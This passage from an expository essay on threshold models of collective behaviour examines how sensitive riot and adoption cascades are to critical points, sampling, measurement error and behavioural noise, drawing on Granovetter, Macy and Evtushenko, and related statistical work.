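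Wiedermann and colleagues found similar jumps when they derived F from a random network in which each undecided person joins once a fixed share of their neighbours has joined. Participation rose sharply when the share certain to act reached somewhere between 15% and 22%, as long as at least about half the population was open to joining.

Only a very wide spread of thresholds rules out jumps. A normal distribution with a standard deviation above about 40 has a slope below 1 everywhere, so its curve can cross the line only once, whatever the mean. With a standard deviation of 50, the slope is never more than 0.8, so an error in F can grow at most fivefold. This is why Bouchaud argues that diverse populations are more stable. In Granovetter's example, more diversity sets off the riot because it adds instigators, but once the spread is wide enough, further changes in the population can move participation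 only gradually.

### Drifting through the critical point

Real populations change over time, but the argument that critical populations are rare treats each one as if its mean and standard deviation were drawn at random. If the standard deviation in Granovetter's example rises steadily from 10 to 15 while the mean stays at 25%, it must pass through the critical value of 12.22.

Bouchaud describes the same process with incentives. As a new product gets cheaper, or a cause more attractive, the share of people who choose it may grow slowly for a long time and then jump, without any sudden event to explain it. The jump happens only if people imitate one another strongly enough. If they can also change their minds, the jump reverses only when the incentive falls well below the level at which it took place.

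A population can drift through a critical point in this way only if attitudes change more slowly than people react to one another. Wiedermann and colleagues think this is typical. They suggest that people move between the certain and undecided groups over months or years but respond to other people's actions within days or months.

A network can pass through a critical point, where it is highly sensitive to change, without a jump in activity. Zhong and Leonard (2019), in *A Continuous Threshold Model of Cascade Dynamics*, modelled a network with a low-threshold group at one end, a high-threshold group at the other and a neutral group between them. As people slowly became more responsive to one another, the network reached a critical point. Activity then jumped if the two outer groups were large enough and their thresholds far enough apart, and otherwise grew gradually.

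Some evidence suggests that real populations come close to the border between gradual and sudden change. Michard and Bouchaud, in *Theory of collective opinion shifts*, studied falling birth rates in European countries, the spread of mobile phones in Europe and the end of applause at concerts. They compared each change's peak speed with its duration. Without imitation, a change that took half as long should be twice as fast at its peak. When imitation is almost strong enough to cause a jump, it should be only about 1.6 times as fast, because peak speed is proportional to duration to the power of −2/3. The measured exponents were −0.62 for birth rates, −0.71 for phones and −0.64 for applause. Some of the applause stopped abruptly, as the model predicts when imitation is even stronger.

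The data were noisy, and countries differ in many ways besides how much people imitate one another. The applause is better evidence, since concerts are more alike than countries, and the applause ended gradually at some concerts and suddenly at others.

A population that is certain to cross a critical point may still spend little time near it. Suppose the standard deviation in Granovetter's example rises steadily from 10 to 15 over ten years. The jump comes after about four and a half years, and the margin is below 0.34 points for only about 11 months. A forecaster who knew F to within 0.34 points could safely predict the outcome on about nine dates in ten.

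However, governments and companies are most likely to want a forecast when participation is already growing, and they may want to know when the jump will come. In this example, the margin changes by about 0.77 points a year. With the same accuracy, a forecaster who also knew how fast the population was changing could predict the date of the jump to within about five months either way.

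## How many people must be measured, and how accurately?

A forecaster who knows F to within the margin at every level of participation will predict the outcome correctly. That requires sampling enough people and measuring each one accurately enough, and both requirements depend mostly on the margin. The theorems used below are published, but the sample sizes and error limits for Granovetter's population are new calculations based on them.

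### A random sample, measured perfectly

Suppose the forecaster picks n people at random from a large population and learns each one's threshold exactly. The share of the sample with thresholds of at most x is then an estimate of F(x). In 1956 the mathematicians Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved a limit on how far the whole estimated curve is likely to be from the true one. As *Deconvolution with Unknown Error Distribution Interpreted as Blind Isotonic Regression* (2018) recounts, they left one constant unspecified, and Pascal Massart found its best value, 2, in 1990. The probability that the estimate is wrong by more than e at any level is at most

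2 × exp(−2ne²).

To keep this probability down to a, the forecaster sets the expression equal to a and solves for n:

n = ln(2/a) / (2e²).

For 95% confidence, a is 0.05 and ln(2/a) is about 3.69. Accuracy to within one percentage point (e = 0.01) then requires measuring 3.69/0.0002, or about 18,400, people.

| Largest error allowed at any level | People needed, 95% confidence | People needed, 99% confidence |
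|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 740 | 1,060 |
| 1 point | 18,400 | 26,500 |
| 0.34 points | 160,000 | 230,000 |

The formula works for any shape of F and does not depend on population size, so a city of one million needs the same sample as a country of 100 million. Raising the confidence level requires fairly few extra people, but making the estimate ten times as accurate requires a sample 100 times as large.

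The last row is the margin of Granovetter's population with a standard deviation of 12.0, where the cascade stops at 4%. With 160,000 people, the forecast has at least a 95% chance of being right, but the forecaster might not know that it is right, because the sample gives only an estimate of the margin. If that estimate were 0.1 points, an error of 0.34 points could easily have produced it. To be confident of seeing a margin larger than the possible error, the forecaster has to halve the error, which takes four times as many people, or about 640,000.

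### What assumptions save

The bound covers every level of participation at once, but predicting that a cascade will stop requires an accurate estimate at only one level. In this population, 6.06% of people would join a riot of 6.4%, which is 0.34 points too few to sustain it. A sample share also varies less near 6% than near 50%. By the usual formula for a single percentage, about 19,000 people are enough to estimate the 6.06% share to within 0.34 points with 95% confidence.

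The forecaster has to know in advance to check the curve at 6.4% participation. At 8%, the curve is only 0.17 points below the line, and showing that it is below would require measuring about 95,000 people.

Assuming a shape for the whole curve further reduces the number of people who must be measured. If the forecaster knows that thresholds are normally distributed with a mean of 25%, they only need to distinguish a standard deviation of 12.0 from the critical value of 12.22. The standard error of an estimated standard deviation is about σ/√(2n), so this requires measuring about 5,600 people. If the mean is also unknown, it requires about 10,000.

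A smaller sample is enough because everyone in it now helps us estimate the low end of the curve. A person's threshold of 45% is not direct evidence about who would join a small riot, but it helps us estimate the standard deviation. We can then use the assumed shape to estimate the low end, though that estimate will be wrong if the shape is wrong.

Suppose that one person in 200 would riot regardless of what others did, and that the other 199 have normally distributed thresholds with a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of 12 points. The whole population then has a mean of 24.9% and a standard deviation of 12.1 points. A forecaster who fits a normal distribution to it will predict that the cascade stops at about 5%, even after measuring millions of people. In fact nearly everyone joins, because the instigators add almost half a percentage point to the share of people willing to riot at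 the point where it would otherwise be 0.34 points too low for the cascade to continue.

The forecaster could catch this mistake by counting instigators, who make up 2.35% of the population rather than the 2.0% the fitted curve implies. But distinguishing a difference this small from sampling error requires a sample of about 7,000 people, more than the 5,600 that seemed enough when the forecaster assumed the curve's shape was right.

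### Random errors widen the distribution

Now suppose each recorded threshold contains a random error, equally likely to make it too high or too low, and unrelated to the errors in other people's thresholds. In a large sample these errors cancel in the average threshold, but they widen the distribution of recorded thresholds. A cascade depends on how many people have low thresholds, and the wider distribution can give the wrong number.

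In Granovetter's population, more people have thresholds just above 6.4% than just below it, because the bell curve is rising there. Random measurement errors therefore move more recorded thresholds down past 6.4% than up past it, so the recorded share below that level is too high.

If independent measurement errors have a standard deviation of s, the recorded thresholds have a standard deviation of √(σ² + s²). With σ = 12.0 and s = 3, this is 12.37, which is above the critical value of 12.22, so the forecast changes from 4% of people rioting to nearly everyone. Measuring more people doesn't correct the forecast, but it does make the forecaster more confident in it. The forecast changes once s exceeds about 2.3 points, and just rounding every threshold to the nearest ten points creates errors with a standard deviation of about 2.9.

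The effect of errors grows roughly with the square of s, so errors of 3 points raise the recorded share at 6.4% by 0.57 points, but errors of 1 point raise it by less than 0.07 points.

In this example the errors exaggerate the chance of a cascade. They can also make a correct forecast look safer than it is. In the population with a true standard deviation of 12.4, nearly everyone joins, but the curve clears the line by only 0.27 points. Random errors move the recorded curve further above the line, so the forecaster overestimates the margin.

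One remedy is to measure each person several times and take the average. Two measurements reduce errors of 3 points to 2.1, just enough to correct the forecast. But the recorded curve is then less than 0.06 points below the line, and by the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz bound, detecting so small a gap reliably would take about six million people. Nine measurements reduce the errors to 1 point and restore most of the margin. Averaging works only if the errors are independent, which they won't be if people remember their previous answers and repeat them.

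Repeated measurements also show how large the errors are, since two measurements of the same person differ only because of error. If thresholds are normal and the forecaster knows that s is 3, subtracting 9 from the recorded variance of 153 and taking the square root recovers the standard deviation of 12.0. The sample needed rises only from about 5,600 to 6,300 people. The forecaster does not need to know s very accurately, because any estimate above 1.9 points puts the population on the correct side of the critical value.

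### Removing noise when the shape is unknown

If the forecaster doesn't assume a shape for the distribution, they have to recover the entire curve from its blurred version. Statisticians call this *deconvolution*. It treats the distribution as a sum of broad and fine waves. Random error flattens each wave by a factor that depends on the wave's length and can be calculated if the distribution of the errors is known. Deconvolution divides each flattened wave by its factor to restore its original height.

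But the division magnifies the sampling error in each wave. If measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, it multiplies a wave 20 points long by about 1.6, one 10 points long by 5.9, and one 5 points long by about 1,200. Offsetting a 1,200-fold magnification would take around 1.5 million times as many people. In practice, statisticians leave out the shortest waves and lose any detail those waves contained.

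Raymond Carroll and Peter Hall showed in 1988 how severe this is for normal errors when estimating the density, the curve whose height shows how common each threshold is. Fan's *On the Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Deconvolution Problem* (1988; journal version 1991) extended the result to other error distributions and to the distribution function F. With normal errors, the accuracy of even the best possible method improves only as a power of the logarithm of the sample size. If the forecaster assumes only that the density has a bounded slope, the worst-case error in F shrinks like 1/ln n. Halving that error requires squaring the sample size, for example from 5,000 people to 25 million.

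These rates describe the worst-case distribution that the assumptions allow. Many familiar distributions, including the normal, are much smoother. Butucea and Tsybakov (2004), in *Sharp optimality for density deconvolution with dominating bias*, argue against judging the whole problem by the worst-case rates. They proved that for very smooth densities, the error shrinks faster than any power of the logarithm of the sample size.

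*Estimation of distribution functions, their jumps and interval probabilities under measurement error* (Mynbaev, Martins-Filho and Brown, 2026) supports this with simulations comparing four methods in samples of up to 5,000. For smooth curves, the measurement errors had a standard deviation one-fifth that of the true values, equivalent to 2.4 points in Granovetter's population. With normal errors and samples of 5,000, all four methods were typically wrong by 0.6 to 0.7 points on these curves, compared with about 0.6 for a perfectly measured sample of the same size. These errors are still about twice Granovetter's margin of 0.34 points.

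The results were much worse where the true curve had a kink, meaning a sudden change of slope, with a typical error of 3.4 to 4.8 points. More data barely helped. With the method that did best in the largest samples, going from 1,000 people to 5,000 reduced the error only from 4.0 points to 3.4.

Clumps, where many people share exactly the same value, were even harder to measure. When Mynbaev and colleagues tried to estimate the size of a clump containing 1% of the population, normally distributed measurement errors made the estimate wrong by 11 percentage points or more, even with 5,000 people. This matters for thresholds because instigators can form such a clump at zero. They are the people a forecaster most needs to count, but measurement error makes them hard to distinguish from people whose thresholds are just above zero.

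In small samples, correcting for measurement error can make the estimate less accurate. Dattner and Reiser (2010), in *Estimation of distribution functions in measurement error models*, simulated samples of 500 with normally distributed errors one-fifth as large as the spread of the true values. For a level with 10% of the true values below it, their corrected estimate of that percentage was typically off by 3.2 points, compared with 1.5 for the uncorrected estimate.

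Deconvolution also requires the shape of the errors, which is harder to learn than their size. Dattner and Reiser estimated what share of 1,615 men in the Framingham Heart Study had high blood pressure. Averaging each man's two examinations gave 22.5%. The corrected figure was 21% if the errors were normal, 18.9% if they followed the more sharply peaked Laplace distribution, and 17.8% if they were lopsided. The choice of shape therefore moved the estimate by about three points, nine times Granovetter's margin, while changing the assumed size of the errors within its plausible range moved the normal figure by less than one point.

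### Errors that everyone shares

A shared bias shifts everyone's recorded threshold in the same direction. For example, people might all overstate their caution to an interviewer. Dattner and Reiser mention the finding that blood pressure readings rise when a medical student is in the room.

If every threshold is recorded b points too low, the whole curve moves b points to the left. Measuring more people does not correct this, because each new measurement has the same bias. Measuring the same people again does not expose the bias either, because it cancels when one measurement is subtracted from the other.

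The largest bias that leaves the forecast unchanged equals the margin, as with a real shift in everyone's thresholds. The table shows this limit and the limits on sampling and random error for three of Granovetter's populations in which the cascade stops early. Each limit assumes the other two kinds of error are absent.

| True standard deviation | People needed if measured perfectly | Largest standard deviation of random errors | Largest shared bias towards low thresholds |
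|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,450 | 7.0 points | 3.6 points |
| 12.0 | 160,000 | 2.3 points | 0.34 points |
| 12.2 | 16 million | 0.7 points | 0.03 points |

Any bias reduces the margin left for sampling error. With a standard deviation of 12.0 and a bias of 0.3 points, that margin falls to 0.04 points, and the required sample grows from 160,000 people to more than 11 million.

The direction of the bias matters too. Recording everyone's threshold too high would make this population look safer than it is, but the forecast that the cascade stops would still be right. In the population with a standard deviation of 12.4, however, recording everyone's threshold 0.27 points too high is enough to make the forecaster miss a cascade that nearly everyone joins.

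A forecaster who knows the size of the bias can subtract it. In one of Dattner and Reiser's simulations, every error was positive, and the raw estimate at the median was wrong by 11 points. Their method, which was given the distribution of the errors, including its average, was wrong by 2.2 points. To learn the average error for thresholds, the forecaster would have to compare recorded thresholds with what the same people do in a crowd, which surveys alone cannot show.

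### The same problem in other models of spreading

Computer scientists met a similar problem when they tried to choose the best people to start a marketing campaign. Instead of thresholds, many of their models give each participant one chance to recruit each neighbour, with a given probability of success. *Stability of Influence Maximization* (He and Kempe, 2015) examines how much errors in these probabilities could change the expected spread.

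One of their tests used 200 people who were all linked to one another. Each recruitment attempt had a 1 in 200 chance of success, so each participant recruited about one other on average, which puts the network at its critical point. The table gives the expected number of participants in a cascade that starts with one person, when every probability is too high or too low by the same percentage.

| Error in every probability | Expected participants if all are lower | Expected participants if all are higher |
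|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.2 | 15.1 |
| 20% | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 66.5 |

He and Kempe also tested artificial networks, a network of 1,768 computer scientists who had written papers together, and one of 274 Twitter users discussing the Haiti earthquake. Errors of about 20% in estimates of social influence, which they think are common, could change the expected spread by as much as the best possible campaign would achieve. With errors of 10% or less, the changes they found were fairly small. But their search method could miss the worst case, so they do not conclude that such errors are safe.

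These are worst cases, in which every error pushes the result the same way, as a shared bias would. Independent random errors are harmless in this model if they average zero. If a probability is equally likely to be 8% or 12%, the chance of recruitment is 10%, the same as if the probability were 10%. Independent errors in recorded thresholds do matter, because they widen the distribution of thresholds. He and Kempe studied the worst case partly because they expected real errors to be shared. For instance, one group of people might consistently under-report how often they take advice.

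Choosing whom to recruit first is often easier than predicting how far a campaign will spread. Erkol, Faqeeh and Radicchi (2018), in *Influence maximization in noisy networks*, added errors to an email network and to the assumed probability of spreading, chose starters using the flawed data, and checked how well they performed in the true network. The starters usually still did well, partly because many groups of starters are almost equally good. The errors did the most harm when the assumed probability was below the critical point and the true probability was above it.

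## Does randomness in behaviour make cascades harder to predict?

In the calculations so far, chance has affected who is in the crowd and who their friends are, but not how anyone decides. Someone with a threshold of 25% never joins at 24% participation and always joins at 25%. Real people are less consistent, because they misjudge the size of a crowd or feel braver one minute than the next. This chance variation from one decision to the next is called *behavioural noise*. Macy and Evtushenko found that, surprisingly, it makes cascades easier to predict in Granovetter's most fragile population. Their result is the main challenge to the view that threshold cascades are inherently unpredictable.

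### A probability instead of a trigger

Nearly all earlier threshold models used fixed triggers. Granovetter and his co-author Roland Soong defended this choice in 1983, because models with random decisions are notoriously hard to solve. Macy and Evtushenko used simulations instead, and replaced the trigger with a logistic function, which is an S-shaped curve. If a person's threshold is T and L per cent of the crowd are participating, the probability that this person participates in the next round is

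p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L))).

The slope m sets how sharply people respond to the size of the crowd. When m is very large, they behave almost as if they had a fixed trigger. Most of the simulations used m = 0.2. At that slope, someone with a threshold of 25% participates with probability 0.5 when 25% of the crowd is participating, 0.27 when 20% is, and 0.007 when nobody is.

Macy and Evtushenko also let participants drop out, so everyone decides again in each round. If joining were permanent, even a tiny amount of noise would eventually bring everyone in, and the final outcome would be trivial to predict.

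### What the simulations found

The first test used crowds of 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99, except for one threshold, chosen at random, that nobody had. With fixed thresholds, the riot stops at this gap. Across 100 such crowds, final participation had a standard deviation of 31 percentage points. Noise reduced this spread only modestly.

The second test used Granovetter's critical population, whose thresholds are normally distributed with a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of 12.2 points. Macy and Evtushenko drew 100 random crowds of 100 people from it. When thresholds strictly determined behaviour, a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone and the rest failed, giving a spread of 42 points in participation. With noise, every crowd reached 100% participation within about 25 rounds.

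They then changed the size of the group, keeping the mean and standard deviation at the same percentages.

| People in the group | Average participation, fixed triggers | Spread, fixed triggers | Spread with noise (m = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 27 points | 21 points after 100 rounds |
| 100 | 25% | 42 points | Near zero after 25 rounds |
| 1,000 | 26% | 41 points | Zero after 10 rounds |

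Noise hardly helped the groups of ten. For the first 75 rounds their outcomes were at least as varied as with fixed triggers.

Unlike a fixed trigger, the logistic curve is both random and gradual, and either property might have caused the result. Elizabeth Bruch and Robert Mare had argued in 2006 that a gradual response makes segregation unstable in Schelling's model. Macy and Evtushenko therefore tried a random rule with a sudden jump at the threshold. People participated with probability 3% below their threshold and 97% at or above it. The cascades escaped again, so a gradual response is not necessary for them to escape.

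This test did not include a gradual response without randomness, but that would probably have worked too, at least in a large crowd. If each person made a partial contribution of p instead of joining with probability p, total participation would follow the same curve.

### Why noise helps

The logistic rule is equivalent to a threshold that shifts randomly. In each round, we add a random amount to each person's threshold, and they participate if the result is at most L. If the random amounts come from a logistic distribution with a standard deviation of π/(m√3), each person participates with probability exactly p. For m = 0.2, the standard deviation is 9.1 points.

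In a large crowd, the share participating in the next round is therefore the share whose threshold plus noise is at most L. The noise leaves the mean at 25% but widens the distribution, just as random measurement error widens the distribution of recorded thresholds. The effective standard deviation is √(12.2² + 9.1²), or about 15.2 points, well above the critical value of 12.22. Without noise, a large crowd from this population stalls at 5.5% participation, but with noise, participation in successive rounds is about 5%, 9%, 15%, 25%, 49%, 95% and 100%.

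The noise temporarily makes some people more willing to participate and an equal number more reluctant. But when few people are participating, most thresholds are above the current level, so noise can bring in many more people than it can keep out.

It also explains the effect of group size. At its closest point, the widened curve is about 4.2 points above the 45-degree line, compared with 0.03 points without noise. Chance differences in who is present still shift the curve, typically by 0.5 points in a crowd of 1,000, 1.6 points in a crowd of 100 and 5.1 points in a group of ten. This typical shift is larger than the 4.2-point margin only in the group of ten. *How many more is different?* (2025) makes the general point that equations for very large populations can fail near certain critical group sizes.

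Widening the spread of thresholds helps less when they are evenly spread, because it changes the distribution only near the ends. In the middle, the curve still lies along the 45-degree line, so participation has no tendency to rise or fall and drifts at random.

A large population with fixed triggers and a standard deviation of 15.2 points would behave in almost the same way, so this explanation does not depend on new noise at each decision. Kreindler and Young (2011) write in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection* that fixed differences between people in a large population have the same effect as logistic noise in their model. The economist Daniel McFadden had noted a similar equivalence for people who choose independently. One person whose preferences change at random between choices looks the same, statistically, as a series of different people with fixed preferences.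 According to *Discrete Choices under Social Influence* (2007), the equivalence can fail when people influence one another.

Jędrzejewski and Mendes (2025), in *When Does Diversity Matter?*, give a condition under which it holds in large, well-mixed populations where people switch between two ways of deciding. At any level of participation, the probabilities of joining and leaving must have the same sum under both. Macy and Evtushenko's rule has the corresponding property, because the probabilities of participating (p) and staying out (1 − p) always add up to 1.

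In a finite crowd, a riot can stall because nobody is ready to be the next to join. If triggers are fixed, it has stalled for good, but with fresh noise everyone decides again in the next round, and somebody may then be ready.

### Where the unpredictability goes

Widening the distribution affects every population, including those that were safely below the critical point. With a mean threshold of 25%, noise of m = 0.2 lowers the critical standard deviation from 12.2 to about 8.4, so a forecaster can no longer be confident about a population with a standard deviation of 8.4, as they could when triggers were fixed. With a mean of 30%, the same noise lowers the critical standard deviation from 15.7 to about 12.9.

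Macy and Evtushenko repeated their simulations for threshold means and standard deviations from 0 to about 100. Noise removed the narrow band of uncertain outcomes that Granovetter had identified, but it created a second unpredictable region among populations where cascades had reliably failed for lack of instigators. With noise, some people act although nobody else has, and these chance instigators sometimes start a cascade. *Spontaneous cooperation for public goods* (Bruggeman, Sprik and Quax, 2018) describes something similar in a model of unplanned protests, where rumours or provocations lead a few people to cooperate by accident and, at a critical level of noise, the rest follow.

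To see how much of the new uncertainty came from noise alone, Macy and Evtushenko gave every crowd the same set of thresholds. Some populations remained unpredictable, but most of the uncertainty disappeared, so most of it had come from sampling error. Calculations for a population with a mean threshold of 25% and a standard deviation of 8 points support this. With noise, a large crowd drawn from this population stalls at about 4%, and the curve's lowest point is only 0.4 points below the line. In a crowd of 100, chance differences in who is present typically shift the curve by 1.1 points, so it stays above the line in some crowds and dips below it in others.

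In these simulations, noise started cascades but never stopped one that would otherwise have succeeded. Macy and Evtushenko therefore suggest that a movement's unexpected failure is more likely to be due to who was present, and an unexpected success to somebody acting out of character. They mention the Arab Spring and the collapse of the Soviet Union as possible examples, but did not test either.

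### How long the forecaster has to wait

With noise, the outcome also depends on how much time the crowd has. In Macy and Evtushenko's supplementary simulations, which ran for up to 500 rounds, cascades succeeded in more populations as time passed. The uncertain region moved but did not narrow.

Kreindler and Young modelled people choosing between an existing practice and a better one whose benefit grows as more people use it. At first, nobody uses the better one. They found that if noise is above a critical level, the expected wait until most people have switched stays below a fixed limit, however large the population. If about 5% of people would try the new practice when nobody else had, the wait is roughly 20 to 50 periods. Below the critical level, the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of people.

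Macy and Evtushenko's conclusion that large groups are better at producing their own instigators holds if the noise has already moved the population past the critical point. But in the population that stalls at 4%, a large crowd is less likely to escape than a small one. The share of people joining varies from round to round by about 2.3 points in a crowd of 100, which is enough to cross a shortfall of 0.4 points quickly. In a crowd of a million it varies by only 0.02 points, so escape would take a very long run of luck. A forecaster could safely predict that the crowd of a million will still be at about 4% next week, but could not safely predict the same for the crowd of 100.

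The effects of noise may also outlast the noise itself. *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026) discusses a technology-adoption game in which a temporary rise in noise past a critical point determines which equilibrium the population settles into. Someone who measured the noise only after it had subsided could not explain why everyone was participating.

### An experiment with noisy decisions

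These results come from models, but *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions* (Mäs and Helbing, 2020) tested the effect of noise in an experiment with people. In each session, 20 participants sat at computers linked in a circle and repeatedly chose red or blue. Each could see the previous choices of four neighbours and earned one unit of money for every neighbour who had picked the same colour. Half the participants also earned a bonus for choosing red, and the other half for choosing blue.

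When the bonus was one unit, people earned more by switching to the other colour once three of their four neighbours had chosen it. When the bonus was three units, they earned more by switching only if all four had. These are thresholds, although everyone in a session had the same one. If people followed them exactly, everybody would keep to their own colour in both versions. If they occasionally deviated at random, the small-bonus version should tip towards a single colour, since two deviations can be enough to convert the whole circle, while the large-bonus version should stay mixed.

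In 96% of decisions, participants chose the better-paying colour given their neighbours' last choices. Yet all three groups with the small bonus soon settled on one colour, as only the noisy model had predicted, while all three with the large bonus stayed mixed for the full 150 rounds.

The deviations followed a logistic curve like the one Macy and Evtushenko assumed. According to the fitted curve, people picked the worse colour about 18% of the time when they lost one unit by doing so, but only 1% of the time when they lost three. Six groups is a small sample, and the model predicted that one colour would win but not which. Still, a forecaster who ignored the 4% of decisions that broke the rule would have been wrong about every group with the small bonus.

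Some of the deviations did not look random. One participant kept choosing their own colour when it no longer paid, and another seemed to be trying to break up the agreement. Mäs and Helbing ran a second experiment, with seven more groups in a different network, to see whether such patterns matter. They concluded that even rare systematic deviations can lead to very different outcomes than random deviations do.

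### Actions that nobody can undo

Some actions, such as joining a riot, can be stopped at any time, while others are impossible to undo, like breaking a window, or hard to undo, like resigning. When joining is permanent, the people who join by chance accumulate. Under Macy and Evtushenko's rule, someone with a threshold of 25% who sees nobody rioting has a 0.7% chance of starting in any one round, but a 49% chance of starting at some point in 100 rounds.

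*Kinetics of social contagion* (Ruan, Iñiguez and colleagues, 2015) models a network in which people who join never leave. Some people can never be persuaded, and everyone else has a small, constant chance of joining spontaneously. Everyone who can be persuaded therefore joins eventually, whatever the thresholds, and only the time this takes can vary. In a network of 10,000 people with an average of seven neighbours each and thresholds of 20%, adoption was fast and mostly driven by imitation when fewer than about 70% of people could never be persuaded. Above that share, adoption slowed to the rate of spontaneous joining.

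The effective standard deviation is no longer a reliable guide when nobody can leave. The probabilities of joining and leaving then add up to a different total for different people, so fixed and fresh variation have different effects. Jędrzejewski and Mendes (2026), in *Unified Framework for Binary-Choice Dynamics*, show how large the difference can be in a disease model where the totals also vary between people. In that model, fixed differences between people help a mildly infectious disease to spread but reduce the final number of cases of a highly infectious one.

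To predict a cascade of permanent actions, a forecaster therefore has to know how often people reconsider. Such a cascade may finish before the crowd disperses if people decide once a minute, but not if they decide once an hour. When people can reverse their actions, this rate has little effect on where the cascade ends up.

### Noise that everyone shares

Noise makes large crowds predictable only because one person's boldness offsets another's caution. A rumour, a change in the weather or a police announcement can make everyone bolder or more cautious at once, and those shifts don't offset each other.

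Suppose the noise in Granovetter's critical population still has a standard deviation of 9.1 points, but is a single shock that raises or lowers everyone's threshold by the same amount for the whole evening. The shock shifts the distribution without widening it. Because the population is almost exactly at the critical point, nearly any downward shift sets off a full riot and any upward shift prevents one. The chance of a riot is therefore about one half, whereas independent noise of the same size made a riot practically certain.

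When variation is shared, as when everyone hears the same rumour, a crowd of ten million is as hard to predict as a crowd of a thousand. Most real noise is probably a mixture of shared and individual variation, and the shared part could be large among copies of one AI system.

### Noise in the crowd and noise in the record

A forecaster can easily confuse behavioural noise with measurement error, because both widen the distribution by the same formula. Measurement error affects the forecaster's estimate, but only behavioural noise changes what the crowd does. Suppose the thresholds in a large population have a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of 10 points, and people's answers to a survey vary by a further 9.1 points each time they are asked.

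| Source of the variation | What the forecaster does | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the survey | Leaves it in | Nearly everyone joins | Stops at 0.8% |
| Errors in the survey | Averages it away | Stops at 0.8% | Stops at 0.8% |
| Noise in behaviour | Leaves it in | Nearly everyone joins | Nearly everyone joins |
| Noise in behaviour | Averages it away | Stops at 0.8% | Nearly everyone joins |

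Averaging several measurements of each person corrects for random measurement error, but it gives the wrong forecast if the variation is in people's behaviour. To find out which kind of variation it is, the forecaster would have to watch the same people face the same level of participation more than once.

If the variation is real and independent, however, forecasting can become much easier. The forecaster needs only the share of people who would join at each level on a single occasion, not anyone's average threshold. In the population with a standard deviation of 12.2 points, noise of m = 0.2 reduces the sample needed from about 16 million people to about 1,050, provided each person's response includes the noise of that occasion. The populations that need large samples are then those that the noise has brought to the critical point, such as the one with a standard deviation of 8.4 points.

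## How well have people's thresholds been measured?

A forecaster needs data on real people's thresholds to use any of these calculations. Granovetter warned that thresholds are hard to measure before people act, because they are dispositions. If a riot stops at 4% of the crowd, observers can't see who would have joined at 10%.

He compared thresholds to demand curves in economics, which give the quantity a shopper would buy at every possible price. Most of those prices never occur, so nobody observes most of the curve. Economists can still use demand curves, partly because they can infer a good deal from shoppers' characteristics and from how markets behave, and partly because they rarely need the exact curve. They mainly need to know how far conditions can change before the outcome does, which for a cascade is the margin.

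A person's threshold also varies from one situation to another. In Granovetter's account, it depends on what the person stands to gain or lose on a particular occasion, and the arrival of a large police force can change it in the middle of an evening. Granovetter claimed only that thresholds often stay the same long enough for a crowd to reach an equilibrium. A forecaster therefore can't measure a city's thresholds at one protest and assume that they will be the same at the next.

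### Thresholds from the order of joining

One way around the problem is to wait until people have acted, and take each person's threshold to be the number who joined before them. Granovetter suggested this method but called it tautological. If 100 people join a riot one at a time, the method gives the first person a threshold of 0, the second a threshold of 1, and the last a threshold of 99. It would assign these same thresholds, which describe the most fragile crowd possible, even if all 100 people were instigators with actual thresholds of 0.

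The order in which people joined shows who was more willing than whom. A forecaster can look for characteristics that early joiners share and use them to predict thresholds in places where no one has joined yet.

David Dozier tried this in a 1977 dissertation, which Granovetter summarises. He had data on 23 Korean villages, including the month each woman first used family planning, if she did so between 1964 and 1973. He used 18 villages to estimate regression equations that predict a woman's threshold from her characteristics. He applied these equations to the women in the other five villages and used the rule r(t+1) = F(r(t)) to predict how many would adopt family planning. For comparison, he made forecasts with standard regression methods that ignore thresholds.

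When the equations explained less than half of the variance in thresholds, the threshold model did worse than the standard methods. Above one half, its accuracy improved sharply. It then did far better than the standard methods, and many of its predictions were almost exactly right.

Weak equations can do so badly because they leave out the variation they cannot explain, so predicted thresholds vary less than true ones. Suppose true thresholds are normally distributed with a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of 15 points, in which case nearly everyone joins. If an equation explains half the variance, its predicted thresholds have a standard deviation of only 10.6 points. A forecaster who treats these as the real thresholds will predict that the cascade stops at about 1%. To predict the outcome correctly, the forecaster needs an equation that explains at least 66% of the variance, or must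 add the missing variation back in.

Dozier's best results probably overstate what a forecaster could have achieved at the time. Some of his variables could not have been measured before the period began, and these were closely correlated with the thresholds they were supposed to explain. The test also covered only five villages.

### The opacity problem

In a village or on a social network, people mostly watch their own contacts. Researchers therefore often take a person's threshold to be the number of contacts who had joined by the time that person did. Berry, Cameron and colleagues (2018), in *The Opacity Problem in Social Contagion*, show that this number is often too high, because people don't check on their contacts constantly. Someone who puts their phone away for an hour may return to find that four friends have joined, and join at once, when one friend might have been enough.

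Their smallest example has three people who all know one another. Ann has a threshold of 0, and Ben and Cal each have a threshold of 1 (the names are added here). Ann joins first. If Ben joins next, Cal sees two participants by the time he joins, so his threshold is recorded as 2. If Cal joins before Ben, Ben's threshold is recorded as 2 instead. No order of joining gives the right threshold for all three.

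The record is more useful if it also shows when people looked and did nothing. Suppose Ben looked when nobody had joined and did nothing, but joined when he next looked and saw that only Ann had. His threshold must be 1. If Cal did nothing when nobody had joined, but joined when he next looked and saw that two people had, his threshold could be 1 or 2. The record gives an exact threshold only if exactly one more contact joined between a person's last refusal and their decision to join, and otherwise it gives a range.

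Berry and colleagues checked every possible network of two to four people, with every set of thresholds that leads everyone to join. In 86 of the 115 combinations, at least one person's threshold was always uncertain. They then simulated networks of 1,000 people.

| Average number of contacts | People who joined | Thresholds known exactly | Share of joiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 721 | 113 | 16% |
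| 16 | 924 | 43 | 5% |
| 20 | 983 | 13 | 1% |

The problem is worse for people with more contacts, because more of those contacts are likely to join between one look and the next. The errors can also change the shape of the distribution. In one simulation, 5% of people started the cascade and everyone else had a threshold of exactly 20%. The recorded thresholds were spread almost evenly from low to high, and about a tenth of people appeared to need all their contacts to join first.

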